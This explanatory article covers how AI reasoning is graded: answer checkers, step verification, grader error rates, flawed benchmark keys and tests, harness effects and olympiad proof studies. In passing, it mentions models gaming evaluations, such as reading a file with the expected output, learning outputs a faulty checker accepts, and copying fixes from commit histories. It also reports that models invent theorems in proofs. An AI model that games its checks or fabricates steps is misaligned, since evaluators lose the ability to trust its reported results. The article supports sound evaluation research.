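# How AI reasoning is evaluated: final answers, individual steps and inquiry

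## Three ways of judging reasoning, shown on one problem

Evaluating a language model's reasoning means judging how well it works through a problem as well as what it concludes. A language model is an AI system that produces text piece by piece. Most current models write out intermediate work, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The final answer is the part that responds to the question, such as a number, a formula or a choice among options. The grader assigns the score, and may be a person, a short program that compares two strings, or another language model.

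Graders can accept something wrong (a false pass) or reject something right (a false fail). Whether a verdict counts as a false pass depends on whether it is taken to judge the answer or the reasoning. A mark of "correct" can be accurate for an answer even when the reasoning behind it is badly wrong, and much confusion over AI test scores comes from treating a mark for the answer as a mark for the reasoning.

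Evaluators can check the final answer against a reference (final-answer grading) or judge each step of the reasoning trace (step-level verification). They can also test whether the model questions the problem, challenges its own conclusion, seeks evidence and revises (called inquiry-based assessment here).

Answer checking and step checking took much of their present form on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. Its answers are all integers, so a program can grade them by exact string matching. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a "verifier" to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, the kind of model now known as an outcome reward model. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then ran the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on answers with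 feedback on steps. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong, which is nearly the same. But among their right answers, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. (The raters disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges for those two figures overlap.)

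### A right answer with half a proof

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on a single problem. Find all functions f from the real numbers to the real numbers such that

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y) for all real x and y.

The unknown here is a function rather than a number. A solution must show that the proposed functions satisfy the equation and that no others do.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to illustrate a fallacy it calls "Solution by Trial and Error". The solver tries f(x) = 0 and then f(x) = x, finds that both work, and tries f(x) = kx for a constant k. Both sides equal k(x² − y²), so this works for any k. The solver announces these functions as the solutions and stops.

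That example is an illustration, but the paper also includes a real one with the same flaw. The task was to find all functions from the integers to the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model assumed that f was linear, found the correct solutions, and dismissed non-linear functions on the grounds that they would be difficult to fit to the equation.

In the example over the reals, f(x) = kx really is the complete answer. The missing half of the proof is short:

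1. Set y = 0. The equation becomes f(x²) = x f(x) for every real x, and in particular f(0) = 0.
2. Put this back into the original equation to get f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). Every non-negative number is a square, so f(a − b) = f(a) − f(b) for all non-negative a and b.
3. Replace a by a + b in that rule to get f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for non-negative a and b. Any real number is a difference of two non-negative ones, so the two rules together extend the sum rule to all real numbers. In other words, f is additive.
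4. Now work out f((x + 1)²) in two ways. Step 1 gives (x + 1) f(x + 1), which by additivity equals x f(x) + f(x) + x f(1) + f(1). Expanding the square first gives f(x² + 2x + 1), which by additivity and step 1 equals x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1).
5. Set the two results equal and cancel. What remains is f(x) = x f(1), so f(x) = kx with k = f(1).

The proof cannot stop at step 3, which shows only that f is additive. Art of Problem Solving's *2002 USAMO Problems/Problem 4*, a wiki page with two worked proofs, includes a warning that some additive functions are not of the form kx, although none of those satisfies the equation in this problem. A trace that ran "f is additive, therefore f(x) = kx" would be another faulty route to the right answer, though it would look more plausible.

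### What each method makes of it

A final-answer grader compares f(x) = kx with the reference and passes the trial-and-error solution. It would also pass the full proof, the proof that stops at additivity, and a bare "f(x) = kx" with no work. All four answers are correct, but as judgments of the reasoning, every pass except the full proof's is a false pass. A grader that only matches strings can also produce a false fail, for example when a solver writes cx where the reference has kx.

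The problem's age makes the answer even weaker evidence. It comes from the 2002 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Scholes (2002) posted a complete solution online that July in *31st USAMO 2002*. A current model's training data may well include the problem and its answer, a difficulty called contamination.

A step checker should do better, but that depends on its instructions. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Taken literally, that rule finds no mistake in the trial-and-error trace. Each substitution is right, the closing claim is true, and the solver could add the missing argument at the end without undoing anything. The rule works less well for omissions than for errors in grade-school arithmetic, where a bad step usually contains a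 wrong number.

A stricter rule, that each step must follow from what came before, catches the closing claim, because three successful trials do not imply that every other function would fail. But this rule finds no bad step in the shorter version that Mahdavi and colleagues print as their opening figure. There the solver calls f(x) = kx only "a suitable solution", which does follow from the check. The solver has answered an easier question than the one given, and a grader can notice this only by comparing the whole trace with what the problem required.

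Inquiry-based assessment examines the solver's behaviour. One version checks whether the model raises the possibility of other solutions on its own. Trying f(x) = x + 1 and seeing it fail would prove very little, but it would show that the model had not stopped at the first solution that worked. Another version puts pressure on the model, as in the same figure, where a challenger says they are not convinced and asks the solver for a rigorous proof.

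A good reply to that challenge keeps the answer and replaces the argument. It is a poor reply to repeat the substitution, which nobody disputed, or to abandon f(x) = kx, which is correct. The challenge also hints that the argument has a gap, so a model that produces the proof only when pressed has shown that it can find the proof, but not that it would have looked for one unprompted. Someone must then grade the proof, which can reintroduce the errors of step checking.

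"Inquiry-based assessment" is a label for several lines of research published under other names: detection of missing or false premises, self-correction, sycophancy (giving way to a user who pushes back), and multi-round tasks in which a model gathers evidence before reaching a conclusion. There is no standard test by that name and no common score across these lines of research, and a model's result on one may not predict its result on another.

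### What a grader may look for in a step

In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that the existing criteria for a good reasoning step were inconsistent, and sorted them under four headings. The right-hand column lists failures under those headings for the functional equation.

| Quality | What it requires of a step | A failure on this problem |
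|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Its facts agree with the problem statement or with reliable sources | Copying the left side as f(x² + y²), or citing a theorem that does not exist |
| Validity | It contains no logical error and follows from the premises and earlier steps | "f is additive, therefore f(x) = kx" |
| Coherence | Earlier steps supply what it relies on | Using f(−x) = −f(x) before deriving it |
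| Utility | It helps to reach the correct final answer | Noting that f(4) = 2f(2), which is true and leads nowhere |

A step can fail more than one of these criteria at once, and researchers define the criteria differently. Some count a step as valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. The trial-and-error conclusion meets only the weaker requirement.

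Coherence is the most subjective of the four, because people disagree about what a writer may leave out. From partway through, the first proof on the Art of Problem Solving page covers only non-negative numbers, but its conclusion is about all real numbers. The gap is harmless, since the proof has already shown that f(−x) = −f(x), and most mathematicians would fill it without noticing. Scholes spells out the corresponding cases. A strict checker might mark the first proof down, and whether that is a false fail depends on how complete a proof is expected to be.

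Utility conflicts more sharply with validity. One way to measure utility is to let a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This requires only the reference answer, with no human judgement of the steps. But by that measure the guess f(x) = kx is probably an excellent step, since it makes the answer easy to find. A grader based on utility could therefore reward a trace that a grader based on validity should reject. Lee and Hockenmaier note that such steps, which are logically wrong but lead to right answers, can cause people to overestimate how well a model reasons.

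### Reasoning as search, and the trace as a record of it

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of reasoning for evaluators: an adaptive search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. Given a problem q, the solver moves through states s₁ = g₁(q), s₂ = g₂(s₁) and so on, choosing each operation g based on the previous state. It halts at the first state s that meets a stopping condition H(q, s) = 1. Having many steps is not enough, so a fixed recipe of three operations, applied in the same order to every input, would not qualify.

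On this account, the trial-and-error solver's mistake was stopping too early. It stopped once it had found a family of functions that works, but the problem also required ruling out all other functions.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right, memorization and comprehension. Memorization reproduces previously seen text almost word for word. Comprehension, as they use the term, relies on learned associations that still hold when a problem is rephrased. A model that had learned from many contest problems of this type might propose f(x) = kx because their answers are so often linear. How strongly a right answer indicates reasoning therefore depends on what the model has seen before. Someone who has seen three problems of a kind may have to reason through the fourth, but someone who has seen ten thousand may solve the next by habit.

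Their case for looking at the trace is partly theoretical. In the architectures that scale well, a single forward pass, the computation that produces one piece of text, has a fixed depth, so it cannot run a search that gets longer as the problem gets harder. Writing out intermediate results and reading them back removes that limit, at least in idealized models. The case is also practical, because outside researchers usually cannot access the internals of leading systems. Neither reason shows that the trace accurately records how the model got its answer, and their case allows that some reasoning may happen internally.

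This is a question of faithfulness, which means whether the trace reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithfulness is separate from validity. A model could recall f(x) = kx from a solutions page and then write out the five-step proof without having used it to reach the answer, which would make the trace valid but unfaithful. The trial-and-error trace might be an honest record of a bad argument. Reading a trace isn't enough to establish whether it is faithful, so researchers intervene, for instance by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

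## Final-answer grading: from model output to score

Most published scores for AI reasoning come from final-answer grading. Nwadike and colleagues note that developers usually report answer accuracy even for tests they present as measuring graduate-level or general reasoning. A score such as 80% depends on choices that often aren't reported with it: which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had, how a program found the answer in its output, and what counted as a match.

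### From prompt to verdict

FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard maths problems that the research organization Epoch AI maintains, makes a good example because its procedure is public. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, grading works like this:

1. The model receives the problem, the type of answer expected (an integer, say) and a list of rules. One rule asks it to explain its reasoning before it submits.
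2. It can think out loud and run Python code, for up to 30 seconds per run.
3. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit in its next message.
4. It submits a short Python function that returns the answer.
5. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong or missing answer earns 0.

The explanation earns nothing, sound or not.

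Submitting a function also avoids errors in extracting the answer. In most tests, the model gives its answer in ordinary text, often inside a LaTeX "box" command, and a program has to extract it. If the model omits the box or boxes an intermediate result, the program grades the wrong thing or nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

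The grader then checks whether the answer matches the reference. The simplest method compares the two as strings of characters. A symbolic checker parses both as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Programming tasks have no single correct text, so the grader runs the submitted code against unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. A model judge checks whether the answer and the reference have the same meaning.

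Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a rule-based checker rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. The two are equal if the problem asks for an angle, but a program that receives only the two strings cannot determine that it does.

### From verdicts to a score

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Evaluators often take several attempts per problem. Suppose there are N problems and n attempts at each, and that rᵢ of the attempts at problem i are right. The commonest summary, pass@1, estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

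pass@1 = (1/N) Σ rᵢ/n

For the 2024 AIME, a contest with only 30 problems, Huang and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts. With one attempt per problem, one lucky guess would have raised the score by more than three percentage points.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right:

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(n − rᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If three of ten attempts at a problem are right, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Pass@5 overstates how often a user would get the right answer, because someone still has to recognize it among the five attempts.

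Majority vote picks the answer for the user. The evaluator takes the commonest answer among the n attempts, âᵢ, and compares only that with the reference yᵢ:

majority score = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = yᵢ]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the same example, the three right answers win the vote if the seven wrong ones all differ, but lose if four of the wrong ones agree. Voting therefore helps when wrong answers vary, but hurts when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of a 500-problem subset of MATH and 73% of the 2024 AIME. The vote also needs its own equivalence check so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

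### What the grader's errors do to the score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, b the share of right answers that the grader fails, and c the share of wrong answers that it passes. The reported score is then

S = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

With a = 0.80, b = 0.05 and c = 0.02, this gives 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764. The model loses 4 percentage points to false fails and gains 0.4 from false passes.

A grader can wrongly fail only right answers and wrongly pass only wrong ones, so false fails become more common and false passes rarer as the model improves. The table keeps b and c fixed and varies the model.

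| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of reported failures that were right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 16.9% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 49.2% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83.5% |

A very weak model gets too high a score because it gives many wrong answers and the grader passes some of them. The two errors cancel at a = c/(b + c), about 29% here, and above that point the score is too low. Even a perfect model would score 95%. When a model is nearly perfect, most of its recorded failures are correct answers that the grader rejected, so an evaluator who studied them to find the model's weaknesses would mostly find grading errors.

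If b and c are known and are the same for every model, the evaluator can recover the true accuracy with a = (S − c)/(1 − b − c). Rankings also stay the same, because the grader's errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − b − c, here 0.93. However, more attempts per problem do not remove the bias, and pass@k can make it much worse. If each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, a problem that the model never solves will still count as solved 18% of the time at k = 10 and 87% at k = 100. Real checker errors tend to cluster on particular problems, which would lower these percentages.

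### How often answer checkers err

Measuring a checker usually requires a better judge of the same answers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare 8,000 answers with their references. Human annotators nearly always agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then tested three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong open model. On four maths sets, the checkers marked 5% to 22% of the right answers as wrong, and the one that relied mainly on string matching was the worst on every set. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the checkers marked 42% to 65% of the right answers as wrong.

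At least 98% of the answers these checkers passed were right. This figure is their precision, which is easy to mistake for 1 − c. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and its checker has 99% precision and fails 5% of right answers. The wrong answers it passes are under 1% of all answers, but nearly 4% of the wrong ones.

The same study undermines the assumption that b is constant. The checkers marked more correct answers wrong for stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems, whose answers are longer and can be written in more ways. A stronger model can therefore lose more points to checker errors than a weaker one, and the simple correction above would not recover the true gap between them.

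Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that provably keep their meaning, so any rejection is a false fail and no better judge is needed to identify it. Over 307,420 verdicts, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of the answer pairs, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. A model that writes its answers plainly would be wrongly failed less often than these rewrites were, but two laboratories that report using the same library may still be grading quite differently.

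Rule-based checkers can also pass wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker from Xin's audit that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Solvers are likely to make off-by-one errors in counting problems.

Model judges recover many correct answers that rules reject, but their risk of passing wrong ones varies widely. Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a model judge sees only the answers that the rules fail. With the best judge they tested, false fails on the hardest maths set dropped from 12% to 2%, and 98% of the answers passed were still correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a far worse result from a model judge on 500 MATH problems. It failed 81 right answers and passed 168 wrong ones, while a rule-based checker failed 52 right answers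 and passed no wrong ones. At most 419 of the answers were wrong, since at least 81 were right, so the judge passed at least 40% of the wrong answers. One response it wrongly passed had miscopied the sum in the question and left its answer boxes empty.

These two results differ so much that it is hard to give a single error rate for model judges. They come from different judges grading answers from different models. Gupta and Joshi conclude that generative judges lean towards accepting answers, but they also cite a trained scoring model that passed only 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of right ones.

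Two more measurements look alarming partly because of their denominators. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a rule-based checker's false fails came mainly from differences in language, formatting and notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the roughly 226,000 rejections were wrong. This is a share of the rejections, as in the table's last column, so it implies a smaller b whenever the checker passes a fair number of right answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, while a trained model checker accepted 78.7%. Gemini's own grading could be too lenient. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and free text, and it could make mistakes even on multiple choice when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

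Developers also use these checkers to compute rewards when training models on problems with known answers, and a model can learn to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

### Faulty keys and faulty tests

Even a checker that never errs will give the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human review raised the count, and the version Epoch released on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12 (42% in total). In Tier 4, the hardest tier, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal.

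Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Both results make sense, because a wrong answer key mostly penalizes models that solved the problem, and it penalizes them all equally. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits of other benchmarks in which correcting individual items changed the rankings as well as the scores.

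For code, tests replace the answer key. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes its 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. But the projects' maintainers wrote many of these tests to check their own specific fixes.

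OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, of two main kinds:

- Narrow tests (35.5%) insist on details of the implementation. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that names its function differently fails at once.
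- Wide tests (18.8%) check for things that the report did not ask for. One original fix dealt with three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen for being hard to pass, and OpenAI did not claim that most of the benchmark was broken. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score roughly 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

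Contamination makes faulty tests even more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning trace shows that it recalled the parameter was added in a particular release of the software. A model that had not been trained on the project's history could have written equally good code and failed, so passing such tasks is better evidence of prior exposure than of skill.

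OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The figure was 27.4% from an automated pipeline with a final human check, and 34.1% from engineers who reviewed the suspect tasks.

This time the auditors also found tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose that as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. About another quarter of the benchmark has faults that tend to make good solutions fail, so a model that passed everything else would score about 75%. The leading models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Some of the excess may come from correct guesses at the hidden requirements, and some from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds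 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took their fixes from the projects' commit histories.

Lax tests are a general weakness of grading by execution, because errors the tests don't cover go undetected. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests. Pass@k fell by up to 19% to 29%.

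### The software around the model

A harness is the software between the model and the test. It sends prompts, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model sees next. The harness hardly matters on a one-question test, but on a long task it largely determines what earlier information the model can still use.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on the player's progress through the levels and on how many actions the player takes compared with humans, so it still measures outcomes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same private games.

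The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The headline scores use different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare scores within each row.

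| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none than in its best run in the first harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

OpenAI described the mechanism before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.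 OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same effect.

The two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would get from a product that manages its own memory. Comparing one model's score from the first with another's from the second is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated example, also printed in TNW's own launch coverage, which set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was large either way, but a good part of the advertised gap came from the difference in software.

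Changes to a harness can also make earlier and later scores incomparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that Epoch substantially upgraded its software for that benchmark in February 2026, so a jump in scores around that date does not necessarily mean that models improved.

### A sound key, and how long it lasts

When the answer key is correct, final-answer grading is hard to improve on for its purpose. Comparing an answer with a key takes very little computation, even when producing the answer took a lot. A rule-based checker with fixed settings gives the same verdict on the same answer, no matter who runs it or which company's model it grades. When people disagree about a score, they can inspect the particular items in dispute. The FrontierMath correction counts in the method's favour because Epoch could find the bad problems, repair them and score the models again without anyone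 having to settle what good reasoning looks like.

Final-answer grading limits which problems a test can include. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that FrontierMath accepts only problems whose answer is an integer or another concrete expression, such as a matrix, because these are easy to grade. The post also says that contests of this type usually require rather different skills from other mathematics. Much of a mathematician's work ends in a proof, which can't be graded by comparing it with a short answer.

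Even a hard test with a repaired key may not stay useful for long. A chronology on systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the original Tier 4 to 30 June 2025. When the corrected version appeared in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was claiming 98% and describing the test as saturated, meaning that scores had reached the top of its range. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which Epoch discloses.)

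Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41. The two percentages match 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41, so the improvement was four problems, each worth 2.4 percentage points. At this level the test can barely rank the leading models. Two models of unequal ability might each miss one problem or none, and a single error in the answer key could put the weaker one ahead.

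## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Even when the answer key is correct and the checker is accurate, there are at least four ways a model can reach a right answer without reasoning correctly.

The model can guess a formula from small cases. The sums of the first one, two, three, four and five odd numbers are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which suggests n², and that formula is right for every n. The same method fails for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by straight lines joining every pair of n points on it. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests doubling, but six points give 31. Extrapolating from five cases is equally bad reasoning in both problems, yet a grader that checks only the final answer accepts n² and rejects the doubling formula.

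The model can also recall an answer from its training data, or make errors that cancel. For example, when solving −2(x − 3) = 10, it might expand the left side as −2x − 6 instead of −2x + 6. If it then moves the −6 to the right side without changing its sign, it gets −2x = 4 and the correct answer, x = −2. Finally, the model can exploit the test, for example by finding a file that contains the expected output.

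### How many right answers are earned

Judging a model's reasoning from its final answers requires knowing s, the share of its right-answer solutions whose reasoning is sound, meaning that a competent grader would accept the written argument as complete and correct. If a model answers a share a of the problems correctly, it solves a × s of them with sound reasoning. The other a × (1 − s) are false passes if a right answer is taken as evidence of sound reasoning. Two models can both score 80% on final answers, but if s is 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other, they solve 76% and 48% of the problems with sound reasoning.

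The value of s depends on the problems as well as the model. Suppose a model properly solves a share p of the problems and guesses on the rest, with probability g of guessing right. Then a = p + (1 − p)g and s = p/a. With g at 30%, the results are:

| Properly solved (p) | Right answers (a) | Share of right answers that are sound (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 60% | 72% | 83% |
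| 90% | 93% | 97% |

The model in the last row guesses exactly as well as the one in the first, but it has far fewer problems left to guess on. A rising s therefore doesn't show that a model has become less inclined to guess. Harder problems would lower its s again.

### Olympiad problems in 2025

Mahdavi and colleagues tested AI models on problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. They drew on 455 problems from 2009 to 2023, split almost evenly among algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Their seven evaluators were former national-level Olympiad medallists or people who held, or were working towards, a relevant PhD. They marked each solution as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Where a problem had a definite final answer, they also recorded whether the model had found it.

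| Model | Right final answers | Right answers with a correct solution | Correct solutions, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 1.9% |

None of the five models gave correct solutions for more than about one in seven of its right answers. DeepSeek R1 found the most right answers but gave a correct solution for none of them, so its few correct solutions must all have been to problems that ask only for a proof. In four of the models, the most common error was inventing facts, such as theorems that do not exist. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that training models with rewards based only on the final answer encourages this.

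These percentages probably rest on small numbers. Only some of the problems have a final answer to check. The evaluators also evidently graded fewer than 455 solutions each from DeepSeek R1 and o1, since no whole number out of 455 rounds to their overall figures of 3.8% and 1.9%. DeepSeek's 63.2% could be as few as 12 right answers out of 19. Even if 10% of its right answers came from sound reasoning, a sample of 12 would include none of those more than a quarter of the time. The models are also old, from late 2024 and early 2025.

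Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, studied stronger models. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had all taken part in the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect, following guidelines on how much a proof could leave out.

To compare answers with proofs, the researchers used 112 problems from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, generating new attempts where necessary, and the judges then marked the arguments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but when a correct proof was also required, Gemini lost about 8% of that accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

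If those losses are proportions, s is about 0.92 for Gemini and a little over 0.70 for o3. If the 30% means percentage points, s for o3 is closer to two-thirds, because o3 scored 59.5% when proofs were required. Grading errors may explain much of Gemini's loss. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and from this Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Such judges would reject about 5% of proofs even if every proof were valid. If they are as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept an invalid one, an observed loss of 8% corresponds to a true loss of about 3%, and one of 30% to about 28%.

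The retries may also have inflated the losses, since a model that needs several attempts to reach the right answer is more likely to have guessed it. And o3 may have worked out steps it didn't write down, which the judges could not credit.

Of the more than 1,700 incorrect proof attempts in the wider collection, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. o3 produced 109 of those.

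### Newer models

Proof scores have since risen quickly. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and judged them inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. Later that year, *MathArena* reported that the leading models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the competitions it covered, but models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on the expanded MathArena platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

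*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models' attempts at the 2026 IMO, whose six problems were released after every model's training cutoff. A proof earned the full 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in Anthropic's own agent software and in AutoFyn, the report's own harness. AutoFyn's developers have a stake in the comparison between harnesses, but the perfect result in Anthropic's software does not depend on that comparison.

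The medallists reviewed audits that a model had already written, so they may have been less likely to notice flaws the audits had missed. Weaker models still failed to solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs in the two agent harnesses, and GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points out of 42 in its developer's harness and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

These contest results don't give s directly because they don't include a separate mark for each proof's final answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, though that comparison concerns checking proofs, not solving maths problems. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, consists of abstract logic problems that use letters instead of subject matter. Models write, check and repair proofs in a notation simple enough to explain in the prompt, and a program grades their work.

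One task presents 300 short proofs, half of them faulty. The model must decide whether each proof is correct and, if it isn't, identify the first error. Scoring only the yes-or-no verdict is like final-answer grading. Also requiring the model to identify the error tests whether it had the right reason for its verdict. Scores fell when this was required, from 51% to 23% for GPT-4o, from 92% to 82% for o3, and from 97% to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

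Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the gap shrinks for the best models because those models rely less on superficial patterns, and note that they also have little room left to improve. The explanation about superficial patterns may be right, but the guessing formula predicts a smaller gap anyway, since a model that rarely guesses gets few verdicts right by luck. Accepting a sound proof requires no explanation, so a model that answered "correct" every time would score about 50% on both measures and show no gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's three-point loss comes entirely from the faulty proofs, where it amounts to about 6%.

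The paper contrasts its finding with a 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the gap between right answers and sound reasoning widened as models got larger. Both trends are compatible with the guessing formula, in which the share of all answers that are right by guessing is (1 − p)g. That share grows if larger models improve faster at guessing than at solving, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%.

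How much reasoning counts as sound also depends on how strict the checker is. On ProofGrid's 400 basic proof-writing problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with a strict checker and 94% with one that repairs notation and allows minor misuse of the rules. In one case the model described a correct strategy, then grouped a chain of "and" statements from the left when the notation groups them from the right. The strict checker rejected the proof, which is a false fail if the goal is to judge whether the model understood the argument. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer such slips, scoring 93% with the strict checker and 99% with the lenient one.

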